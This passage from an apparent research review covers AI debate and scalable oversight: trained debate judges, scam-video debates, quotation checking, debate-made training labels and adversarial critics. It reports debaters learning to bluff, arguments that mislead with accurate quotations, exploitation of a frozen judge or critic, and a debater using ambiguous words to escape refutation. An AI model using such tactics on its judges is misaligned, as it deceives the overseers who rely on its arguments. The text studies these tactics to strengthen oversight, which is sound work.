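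Stronger debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. When one debater was much better than the other, its skill affected the verdict considerably, whichever side it was on. The judge from step 50 resisted this better than the earlier judges, but still had clear room for improvement.

Methods that take less work than training can also improve a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same data set with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Taking the majority of three verdicts added about 4 points, and putting two to four worked examples in the prompt added about 6. Radhakrishnan's gain from training was 4.6 points. The models and debates differ, and nobody has checked whether the gains are additive, but a trained judge ought to beat these simpler methods to justify the extra work.

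Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 569 examples from debates between people. The judge improved when it was trained to output only the letter of the correct answer, but got worse when it was also trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. They suspect that copying people's reasoning prevents the model from learning to deliberate for itself.

### A judge trained to be calibrated

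Arnesen, Rein and Michael wanted a judge whose confidence could serve as a good reward. Such a judge must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident. It also agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any of them had trained to persuade it, although each consultant was right only half the time. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with consultants about 90% of the time. A judge that agrees too readily makes consultancy look worse than it need be, and debate look better by comparison.

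They therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies with human judges. They trained it to predict each human judge's verdict and stated confidence, although about 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The model learned to imitate careful people rather than match an answer key, so the same training could also be used where no answer key exists. On held-out transcripts of both debates and consultancies, it was more accurate and much better calibrated than before fine-tuning.

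Then they fixed the judge and trained only the debaters, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the judge scored the debates that followed from each. With $C_0$ and $C_1$ as the average confidence that each speech led to, the training target was to prefer the first speech with probability

$$P(\text{first}\succ\text{second})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(C_0-C_1)}},$$

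where $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the debater should prefer the first with probability 0.80. A near tie therefore has little influence on training, whereas the standard version of this method would count it as a clear win.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, whereas training more persuasive consultants brought no such gain. Three versions of consultancy help explain the difference. Accuracy over all stages of training was:

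| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap closes once the judge reads a case for each answer, even if neither side responds to the other. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. Rebuttal, which Irving and colleagues were counting on, seems to have contributed very little here. However, the debaters were small models, and their apparent refutations may have been too weak to make a difference.

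Having an opponent made a difference during training. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech was a repeat from its first. An untrained GPT-4o judging the same models agreed almost perfectly with the trained judge about which debaters were persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about which consultants were (0.51). Apparently, the debaters learned to argue better in general, whereas the consultants partly learned the quirks of one judge.

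The 4-point gain comes from training the debaters, because the judge's weights were fixed by then. Measuring how much the judge's own training contributed would require training the same debaters against an untuned judge and comparing the results.

### Scam videos and cross-fitting

In both of those experiments, the judge's only information came from the debaters. *Beyond Risk Cues* applies the design to a task where the judge has all the evidence. Wang and colleagues collected 6,614 YouTube videos, a third of them scams, and trained a judge to pick out the scams. The difficult cases are harmless videos that resemble scams. For example, a creator who offers subscribers a chance to win a gift card may sound much like a fraudster promoting a fake gift-card generator.

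The ScamCourt system has a prosecution that always argues "scam" and a defence that always argues the opposite. Each side gives an opening and then a rebuttal. Both sides and the judge see the same twelve video frames, title, description and speech transcript. One adapted copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL argues both sides, and another adapted copy is the judge.

ScamCourt's debaters learn by imitation. For every training video, GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for both sides, including three misleading cases for the wrong one. An untrained copy of Qwen3-VL then picked the misleading case that most raised its probability of a wrong verdict. This selection resembles one round of work by a sneaky prover. But the debaters are not trained with reinforcement learning, so they never practise against the judge, and the judge has faced much less pressure than the one in Radhakrishnan's loop.

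The judge should train on debates like those it will read later, which come from a debater much smaller than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's arguments differ from that debater's. The small debater's own arguments match better, but those about the videos it trained on may be unusually good, because its training included GPT-5.5's arguments about the same videos. A judge trained on such polished arguments might misjudge the rougher ones about new videos.

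Wang and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the training videos into two halves with the same mix of categories, train one debater on each half, and have it argue about the other half. Every training video then has a debate by a model that never trained on it, as at test time. A final debater trains on all the training videos and argues about the test videos. The judge trains on the cross-fitted debates and on GPT-5.5's debates. For a quarter of the videos, it also trains without any debate so that it can work without one.

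The table compares this judge with the same Qwen model before training and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos. The test set has 1,324 videos, 436 of them scams. The last column covers 543 harmless videos with features that could suggest a scam.

| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Accuracy | Scams caught | Hard harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.3% | 90.8% | 34.8% |
| Untrained, with debate | 80.9% | 92.0% | 39.6% |
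| Fine-tuned without debates | 92.7% | 87.4% | 7.6% |
| ScamCourt | 93.4% | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Debate without training made the model slightly worse. Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and debate training adds 0.7 points of accuracy. Based on the reported percentages, ScamCourt wrongly flagged 24 harmless videos, compared with 41 for the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but it missed 64 scams, compared with 55. That is a net gain of eight videos out of 1,324, too few to be sure of from one split of the data. The judge may simply have become less likely to label any video a scam. For a platform that removes videos automatically, fewer false alarms could still be worth a few more missed scams.

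A second model, GLM-4.1V with 9 billion parameters, did better. Its accuracy rose from 92.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.4% with ScamCourt. It caught more scams (89.9% against 85.8%) and flagged slightly fewer harmless videos. This makes it more likely that debate training helps, although the kind of error it reduces seems to vary between models.

Wang and colleagues also tested the Qwen judge without a debate to read. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 93.3%, and it flagged 6.1% of the hard harmless videos. Training on debates therefore improved the judge's own reading of a video. Without a debate, the judge kept almost all of its small gain in accuracy and about half of its reduction in false alarms. Reading a debate at test time removed about nine more false alarms, but the accuracy figures imply that it also made the judge miss nearly as many more scams. A developer could reasonably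 use debates for training and then run the judge alone, which would take much less computation. Wang and colleagues did not test the judge without cross-fitting, so how much that step contributes is unknown.

### How much of the gain comes from the debate?

A fourth trained judge allows comparison across tasks. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had two debaters argue about whether a factual claim was true, and trained a moderator, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide. The claims came with verdicts from professional fact-checkers but no debates, so the researchers generated the debates with language models. When the untrained moderator reached the right verdict, they trained it on its own justification. When it was wrong, another model wrote a justification that led from the same debate to the right verdict, and they trained the moderator to prefer that to its original answer. They did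 not train the debaters, so they did not need cross-fitting.

Each row below gives a judge's accuracy with and without training and with and without a debate.

| Task | Untrained, no debate | Untrained, debate | Trained, no debate | Trained, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages (Claude 2) | 67.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Scam videos (Qwen3-VL) | 82.3% | 80.9% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Claims, fact-checkers' evidence (Llama 3.1) | 61.4% | 68.6% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
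| Claims, retrieved evidence (Llama 3.1) | 45.6% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 72.0% |

When the passage is hidden, training without debates doesn't help, because the judge has no evidence to learn from. When the judge can see the passage, training on labels alone adds 10 to 25 points, and including debates adds another 0.7 to 3. The gain from training on debates is therefore large compared with an untrained judge, but small compared with a judge trained on the same labels.

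Scalable oversight is mostly about a case between these two, where the judge can see the evidence but isn't capable enough to make full use of it, as with a long proof or program. None of these experiments covers that case. In the scam and fact-checking experiments, the judge was roughly as capable as the debaters, and in Radhakrishnan's experiment, the debaters' only advantage was access to the text.

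Results from He and colleagues suggest that training specifically on debates teaches a judge that disagreement between two confident advocates doesn't make the evidence balanced. With retrieved evidence, their untrained moderator wrongly gave the verdict "conflicting evidence" 26.2% of the time when it read debates, against 12.6% for the same model working alone. After training, the figure was 1.5%. The moderator also had to learn from its mistakes. When it trained only on debates it had already judged correctly, its accuracy with retrieved evidence was 67.2%, below the 70.2% of the model trained without debates.

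Even the small gains may not all be due to argument. ScamCourt's judge trains on two kinds of debate and on some videos without debate, so it probably gets more practice with each video than the model it is compared with. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) separated the effect of competition in adversarial training from the effect of the training material that competing and non-competing models shared, and found that competition added nothing. It tested models that reason about law, not judges of debates, but a similar control would be useful here. A second judge would be trained for just as long on the same videos, with neutral summaries in place of arguments.

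### Checking quotations

All these judges rely on evidence that advocates have chosen, and a judge that cannot see the source cannot tell on its own whether a quotation is real. Radhakrishnan and Khan and colleagues use a simple program to check quotations. The debater puts each quotation between markers, the program searches the passage for the exact words, and the judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only the verified ones.

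Checking quotations matters a great deal when the judge can't see the text. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and let debaters use only their own words, the judge became less accurate, because debaters can lie about a story more easily when they don't have to quote it. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and argument, so free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept free argument because it is easier for people to read and closer to how anyone would use debate in practice. They also warn that their results may not carry over to settings without checkable evidence, where a debater could invent a whole alternative story.

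A program that looks for exact matches rejects a quotation with one miscopied word just as it rejects a complete invention. In one of Radhakrishnan's transcripts, the question is whether a character called Dan took another, Blote, to a time-machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer is the prison, but the argument for it depends on a passage that the program had marked as unverified, in which their flying vehicle passes through a barred door. The argument for the factory consists of verified quotations, including Blote's remarks that this "must be the assembly area" and that the machines have a "bar-type construction".

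The passage appears to be a joke in which Blote mistakes the bars of a cell for part of a machine. The quotation in the factory argument is accurate, but the argument is wrong because it treats Blote's mistake as fact. A judge that strictly followed its instructions would believe the verified quotation and ignore the unverified one that explains it. However, Khan and colleagues found that language models sometimes believe unverified quotations even when told not to. That could help in a case like this, but in others it gives a liar a chance to deceive the judge.

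Exact quotations can misrepresent their sources outside fiction too. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) examined answers with citations and found that, when an answer consisted of direct quotations, citations misrepresented their sources only by taking words out of context. In one example, a system answered a question about property rights in India with a sentence copied exactly from a web page, where it was one of the statements in a multiple-choice exercise that asked which were correct.

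Selective quotation is hard to notice because the quoted words are true. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models distort true information, draws on psychological research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations in which people and language models tried to persuade someone, sometimes of a wrong answer. True but misleading statements were associated with 58% higher odds of success, after allowing for other features of the conversation. Both human and AI raters agreed less on which statements were misleading than on any other category. Persuaders in that study almost never made misleading statements without also making false ones, but they were free to lie. A debater facing a quotation checker has more reason to mislead with true statements.

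An opponent can help by quoting context that a dishonest debater leaves out, but only if it finds the right passage. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people judged human debaters, 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancy involved evidence that a dishonest consultant had kept from them. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the figure was 74%. Judges asked for the evidence but often failed to get it, and could not tell whether a consultant was hiding something. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of error was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of cases.

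ScamCourt checks citations in much the same way. A quotation passes if it appears word for word in the source that the debater named. A reference to a video frame passes if the frame exists, whatever it shows. The judge is also told that a debater may have misinterpreted a verified quotation. Two published cases show why this warning is necessary, since all 25 citations in them pass although one side in each case is wrong. In one, the prosecution presents a gift-card giveaway as a scam. In the other, the defence presents an invitation to join the BitConnect investment scheme as an investigation of it, because the video's title is a question about whether BitConnect is a scam.

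Wang and colleagues measured how often such arguments succeed. Their misled rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the judge reads an argument for the wrong side. GPT-5.5 wrote these arguments using only genuine evidence. The judge read either the misleading opening alone or a full debate with openings and rebuttals from both sides.

| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Misleading opening alone | Full debate |
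|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned without debates | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| ScamCourt | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Resistance to being misled is a much clearer benefit than the gain in accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at recognising scams but easier to talk out of a correct verdict. Adding the other side's case reduced its misled rate from 12.9% to 3.3%, and training on debates reduced it to 2.2%. Combining the two reduced it to two or three videos out of more than 1,200, so each adds some protection beyond what the other provides.

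The comparison somewhat favors ScamCourt. The model fine-tuned without debates saw no arguments in training, so part of its weakness may come from unfamiliar input. GPT-5.5 had also written many of the arguments that ScamCourt's judge trained on, and the same untrained Qwen model selected the most misleading ones for training and for testing. The judge had not seen the test videos, but it had trained on the same style of attack. Two much larger models without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, were misled by the misleading openings even less often, at rates of 0.7% and 0.8%. General ability evidently provides some of the same protection, but in scalable oversight the judge is usually the weaker model, and training may be the only way to give it that resistance.

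## Can debate supply training labels where no answer key exists?

The judges in the previous section learned from known answers and used debates as extra evidence. If nobody can check the answer to a question, the debate's verdict would have to serve as the training label, so any wrong verdict would become a wrong label.

### How wrong verdicts reach the verifier

Suppose a developer has 1,000 programs that should return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and no tests to run on them. Of these, 600 work, 100 mishandle repeated values and 300 have other bugs. Two models debate each program, and 900 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts are right. The developer then trains a verifier on the verdicts as if they were all correct. Assume for simplicity that the verifier can tell the three groups apart and learns the more common label in each.

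If the errors are random, the judge gets 10% of each group wrong. It rejects 60 working programs and accepts 10 with the repeated-value bug and 30 with other bugs. The more common label in each group is still the right one, so the verifier classifies all 1,000 programs correctly and is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

Now suppose the errors follow a pattern. Alice always claims that the user's lists never contain repeated values, and the judge always believes her. The judge passes all 100 programs that mishandle repeated values and gets every other verdict right, so the verifier learns to accept that bug.

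| | Random errors | Patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Debate verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Verifier's verdicts that are right | 100% | 90% |
| Verifier's agreement with new debate verdicts | 90% | 100% |

The last row matters because a developer without an answer key can only check the verifier against more debates. That check makes the verifier with the blind spot look perfect and the good one look flawed.

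The same point holds more generally. Let $p$ be the true share of working programs in a group and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a verdict on one of them is wrong. The share that the debates label as working is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the more common label stays correct. With patterned errors, $\varepsilon$ differs between groups. In the example, it is 0 for most programs and 1 for those with the repeated-value bug, so the verifier learns the wrong label for programs with that bug. More debates of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong label.

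The damage grows if the verifier's scores are then used to reward a generator. Random errors left this verifier with no weakness to exploit, but patterned errors taught it to give full marks to any program that sorts the list and takes the second-to-last entry. If half of the generator's programs come to do this, the verifier's accuracy falls from 90% to at most 50%.

Real models behave less neatly than this, but *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) gives a mathematical bound based on the same idea. A strong model can correct the mistakes in a weak model's labels when it can't easily fit those mistakes without making others. Random errors are hard to fit because no simple rule describes them, whereas the rule "accept programs that ignore repeated values" is easy to learn. But a large model can learn even arbitrary errors if it trains on them for long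 enough. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues) reports that strong models overfit significantly to weak supervision because they are so good at fitting wrong labels.

Debate verdicts probably contain both random and systematic errors. Random errors vary when the same models debate the same question again, so a developer can reduce them by averaging the verdicts of several debates. Averaging doesn't correct systematic errors, such as those from a judge that always prefers the longer speech or a critic that always overlooks the same kind of bug.

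### A first attempt in 2024

The earliest experiments with debate-made labels come from research on weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measures how far the strong model outperforms the weaker one. OpenAI researchers introduced this set-up in 2023 as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a debate to the labelling step. Each item paired a school-level science question from the SciQ dataset with a proposed answer that was either right or wrong.

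1. Two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters explain their positions, one arguing that the answer is right and the other that it is wrong.
2. For two more rounds, each copy revises its explanation after reading the other's.
3. A Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters reads the final explanations and replies "Yes" or "No".
4. Another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, the student, trains on 5,000 of these labels, half of them "Yes" and half "No".

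The researchers did not train the weak model, and they decided when to stop training the student by checking it against the weak model's labels. They used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they had the 7-billion-parameter model supply neutral background knowledge instead of a debate.

| What the weak model read | Its labels that were right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
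| Question and answer only | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| One round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Debate made the labels, and the student trained on them, slightly worse. Sang and colleagues attribute this to the models. The debaters had not been trained to follow instructions, and the weak model seems to have been confused by the longer text. For example, one question asks what organic chemistry is the study of, and the proposed answer is "hydrogen". Without the debate, the weak model rejected this answer and explained that the subject is carbon compounds. After reading one debater call hydrogen the most abundant element in living organisms and the other correctly point to carbon, it answered "Yes". The researchers also suggest that debate may not suit questions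 with objective answers, but more recent results on code and logic make that unlikely.

In every row, the student is 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate than its labels. It had probably learned most of the science already, and the labels mainly taught it what the task was. This suggests that random errors in the labels do limited harm, but also that better labels help the student only modestly. Background knowledge improved the labels by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2.

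### Debates as evidence for the model that writes the labels

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), by a different team from the theoretical paper, got a better result by training the weak model first. The study split up to 20,000 items from each of four data sets in half. Two copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters debated every item for three turns, and the weak model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, read the transcript along with the question. The weak model trained on the first half with the true answers and then labelled the second half. The student, also the 14-billion-parameter model, trained on those labels. Debate therefore serves only as evidence while the weak model trains, and the labels that the weak model later writes need no answer key.

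The labels were the averaged predictions of four weak models, each trained on a different set of debates about the same items. The results below are accuracies on test items.

| Data set | Weak model, no debate | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
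| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Lang and colleagues summarise such results by the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the weak model and a student trained on the truth that a method covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak model}}{\text{student with true labels}-\text{weak model}}.$$

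For SciQ, debate raises this from $1.5/3.4\approx 44\%$ to $2.6/3.4\approx 76\%$. The percentages look more impressive than the accuracies because the whole gap is only 2 to 4 points wide. For AnthropicHH, the measure reaches 70%, but even the student trained on true labels is barely better than chance, so that result is not useful evidence about debate. On the other three data sets, debate adds 0.6 to 1.1 points over ordinary weak labels.

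Most of this gain comes from having several different debates. With one weak model reading one debate per item, the student's accuracy rose by 0.2 points on each of those three data sets. Four weak models that shared the same debates did little better. The student reached 92.6% on SciQ only when each weak model had its own debates. Three such models were clearly worse than four, while five or six were no better. This fits the argument about random errors, since a bad argument that appears in only one of four transcripts has less influence on the average. The results don't show how much the competition between debaters contributed. Four different neutral explanations of each item might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

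Lang and colleagues give an example debate to show how hard it is to get away with a lie, but the example is not very reassuring. The question asks what people use to lift heavy magnetic materials such as scrap iron, and the correct answer is electromagnets. The opponent claims that electromagnets can hold these materials but are too weak to lift them. The defender replies that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials, so the argument is flawed. This reply gives no evidence, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to believe either side. A model trained on thousands of labelled debates may pick up subtler signs of who is right, but those signs could fail on other kinds of question. Longer debates didn't help either, as accuracy fell steadily after the third turn.

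### When is a verdict accurate enough to be a label?

Much stronger models were available by 2026, and Elasky and colleagues used them to measure the quality of debate verdicts directly. Their debates are less combative than most because the critic can agree with the proposer. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. None of the models was specially trained for this. The main baseline is consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic.

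The original paper covered competitive programming and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from coloured grids. In June 2026, the team rewrote the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and added olympiad-level mathematics, for a total of eight pairings of debater and judge.

The judge's score is macro-F1, because judges in consultancy tend to accept almost everything. Let $T$ be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $F$ the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and $M$ the number of correct solutions it rejects. The F1 score for correct solutions is $2T/(2T+F+M)$. The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 score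 for wrong solutions is zero.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
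| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate beats consultancy by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight pairings. In those five, plain accuracy rises by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In the other three, the gains are 1.5 points or less and could be due to chance.

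However, the comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate on the mathematics problems, because the proposer's defence of its own solution made every judge worse than reading the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate only returns the judge to about the score it had without any argument (0.746 against 0.750). A developer who wants labels would normally start by showing the judge only the solution. Compared with that baseline, debate clearly helps in four pairings, does almost nothing in three and hurts in one.

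In the three pairings on code and logic where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement if the verdicts are used to reward a generator, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces faulty reasoning.

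The result depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 7.3. Debate still outperformed consultancy on code when a second independent consultant was added so that both methods used about the same amount of computation.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help, based on the pairings in the original paper:

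- **The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone.** A model is usually better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this was true in every pairing and did not predict where debate would help. What mattered was the critic's lead over the judge. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.
- **The judge must check the critic's objection and not just summarise it.** In the pairings that benefited, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that it gave after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

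The evidence for these two conditions is thin. It comes from five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it's impossible to tell which mattered more. The pairings that benefited also had the most capable models.

Checking also protects the judge less than these rates suggest, because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of verdicts it got right) for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since those are where a good critic mainly goes wrong. But the team concludes that the judge was probably accepting the critic's answer without checking it much of the time, despite instructions to check both sides.

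This is a serious problem for training labels, because if the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, the critic's mistakes end up in the labels. Those mistakes are unlikely to be random, and most were failures to object to a wrong solution. The proposer and critic were also the same model, and the judge came from the same family, so all three may overlook the same kinds of bug. A verifier trained on such labels could learn the kind of blind spot described above. A reader of the post suggested using critics from other model families, and the team planned to test this.

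Another commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections. The first was that letting the critic agree makes this more an elaborate grader than a debate. The second was that macro-F1 might favour debate only because debate makes judges less likely to say yes. The team answered the second by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. The first objection still stands, because these critics had no incentive to win, whereas critics trained against a frozen judge learned to bluff.

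One solution, one critique and one verdict may be enough for labelling, since the speeches after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. Where debate helped in the original paper, verdicts with and without those later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a verifier or a generator on their labels, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee a better model. They recommend first checking whether the critic outperforms the judge on the relevant kind of question. That check needs some known answers, although far fewer than training would, and known answers can be wrong. The team abandoned several data sets because of faulty labels, and its debates about one set of programming tasks exposed so many mismatches between instructions and tests that the team produced a corrected version.

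### Checking one objection at a time

A judge in these experiments must decide whether a whole solution is correct. In RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), the method of Wu and colleagues, an outside validator rules only on the one likely error that the critic names. Let $s$ be the task, $a$ the generator's answer and $c$ the test or claim that the critic picks. The validator returns $R(s,a,c)=1$ if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and the rewards are

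$$r_{\text{generator}}=R(s,a,c),\qquad r_{\text{critic}}=1-R(s,a,c).$$

For the program with the repeated-value bug, the critic might submit the list 3, 8, 8. The validator runs the program, gets 8 instead of 3, and awards the critic the point. If the critic had submitted 3, 5, 8, the program would have passed and the generator would have won.

As in the original debate game, one check can replace all the others only if the critic picks the hardest one. A real critic sometimes misses it, and a faulty answer then earns the full reward. A pass therefore shows only that this critic found nothing wrong, which is stronger evidence when the critic is more skilled.

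Wu and colleagues first tried RLAC on short biographies, with 120 people as subjects for training and 50 for testing. FactScore, the main measure, is the share of a biography's factual claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks used in training |
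|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact and used less than a fifth as many checks. Three runs with a smaller model showed a similar lead (0.831 against 0.793). However, the validator is part of the FactScore system that also produces the final scores, so errors in that system could raise the scores of both methods that trained on it.

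The improvement was smaller on code. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct across several programming benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the full set of tests. RLAC used about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000 and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.9 million.

One transcript shows what the critic learned. The task was to write a function that resizes a drawing and fills the new area with empty pixels, but the generator's program also erased the existing drawing. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the bug makes no difference. The trained critic tested it by resizing a filled two-by-two canvas to three by three, which exposes the bug.

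When the researchers froze the critic, the generator learned the critic's habits. It began to write fewer facts in the biographies, which gave it a slightly higher FactScore than RLAC in that comparison (0.825 against 0.817) but only about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

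All this depends on the validator. It must check that the critic is objecting to something the answer actually contains. For biographies, it first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to. It must also settle the disputed point without relying on the critic. For code, the critic supplies only an input, and the validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on it and compares the outputs. A critic therefore can't win by miscalculating the right answer, as one did with the star-shaped network in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. Finally, the validator's rulings must be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, training slightly lowered the generator's FactScore, from 0.619 to 0.607.

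These requirements limit how far RLAC can go without an answer key. Wikipedia serves as the key for biographies. The reference solutions for code come from another language model, but the researchers kept only those that passed the data set's own tests. A research plan has no comparable reference. A debate judge could rule on the critic's single objection instead, and might judge it more accurately than the whole plan, but the critic would then again gain from any false claim that the judge believes.

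The weaker model can also give advice instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. On a test of following instructions, with sixteen attempts allowed, the stronger model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks alone and on 90.8% with the critiques. It still reached 88.0% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so much of the gain may come from the chance to revise. To train on this advice, Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so the method needs an answer key or some other reliable check.

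## What do several provers and cross-examination add to a learned verifier?

In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and each sees everything the other says, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. A verifier can also question two provers that argue for the same verdict, as long as it questions them separately. Neither prover has an incentive to expose the other, but they will struggle to keep a false story consistent if neither knows what the other has said.

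In separate questioning, a third model, Carol, replaces Bob and joins Alice in claiming that the program correctly returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The verifier can catch them contradicting each other about the list 3, 8, 8, but it has to come up with that list itself. In a debate, Bob would supply it. Training might teach the verifier to choose good questions.

### Questioning an earlier copy of an opponent

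Cross-examination adds separate questioning to a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Barnes and Christiano with introducing it in 2020. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people about physics puzzles, in which the side defending a wrong answer repeatedly avoided refutation by using ambiguous words.

Suppose Alice defends her program with two claims:

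1. The program returns the second-largest value in the list.
2. The user asked for the second-largest value in the list.

Together the two claims imply that the program works, but they are true under different definitions of "second-largest value". If repeats count, the second-largest value in 3, 8, 8 is 8, and only the first claim is true. If repeats don't count, it is 3, and only the second claim is true. Alice replies that repeats count when Bob attacks the first claim, and that they don't when he attacks the second.

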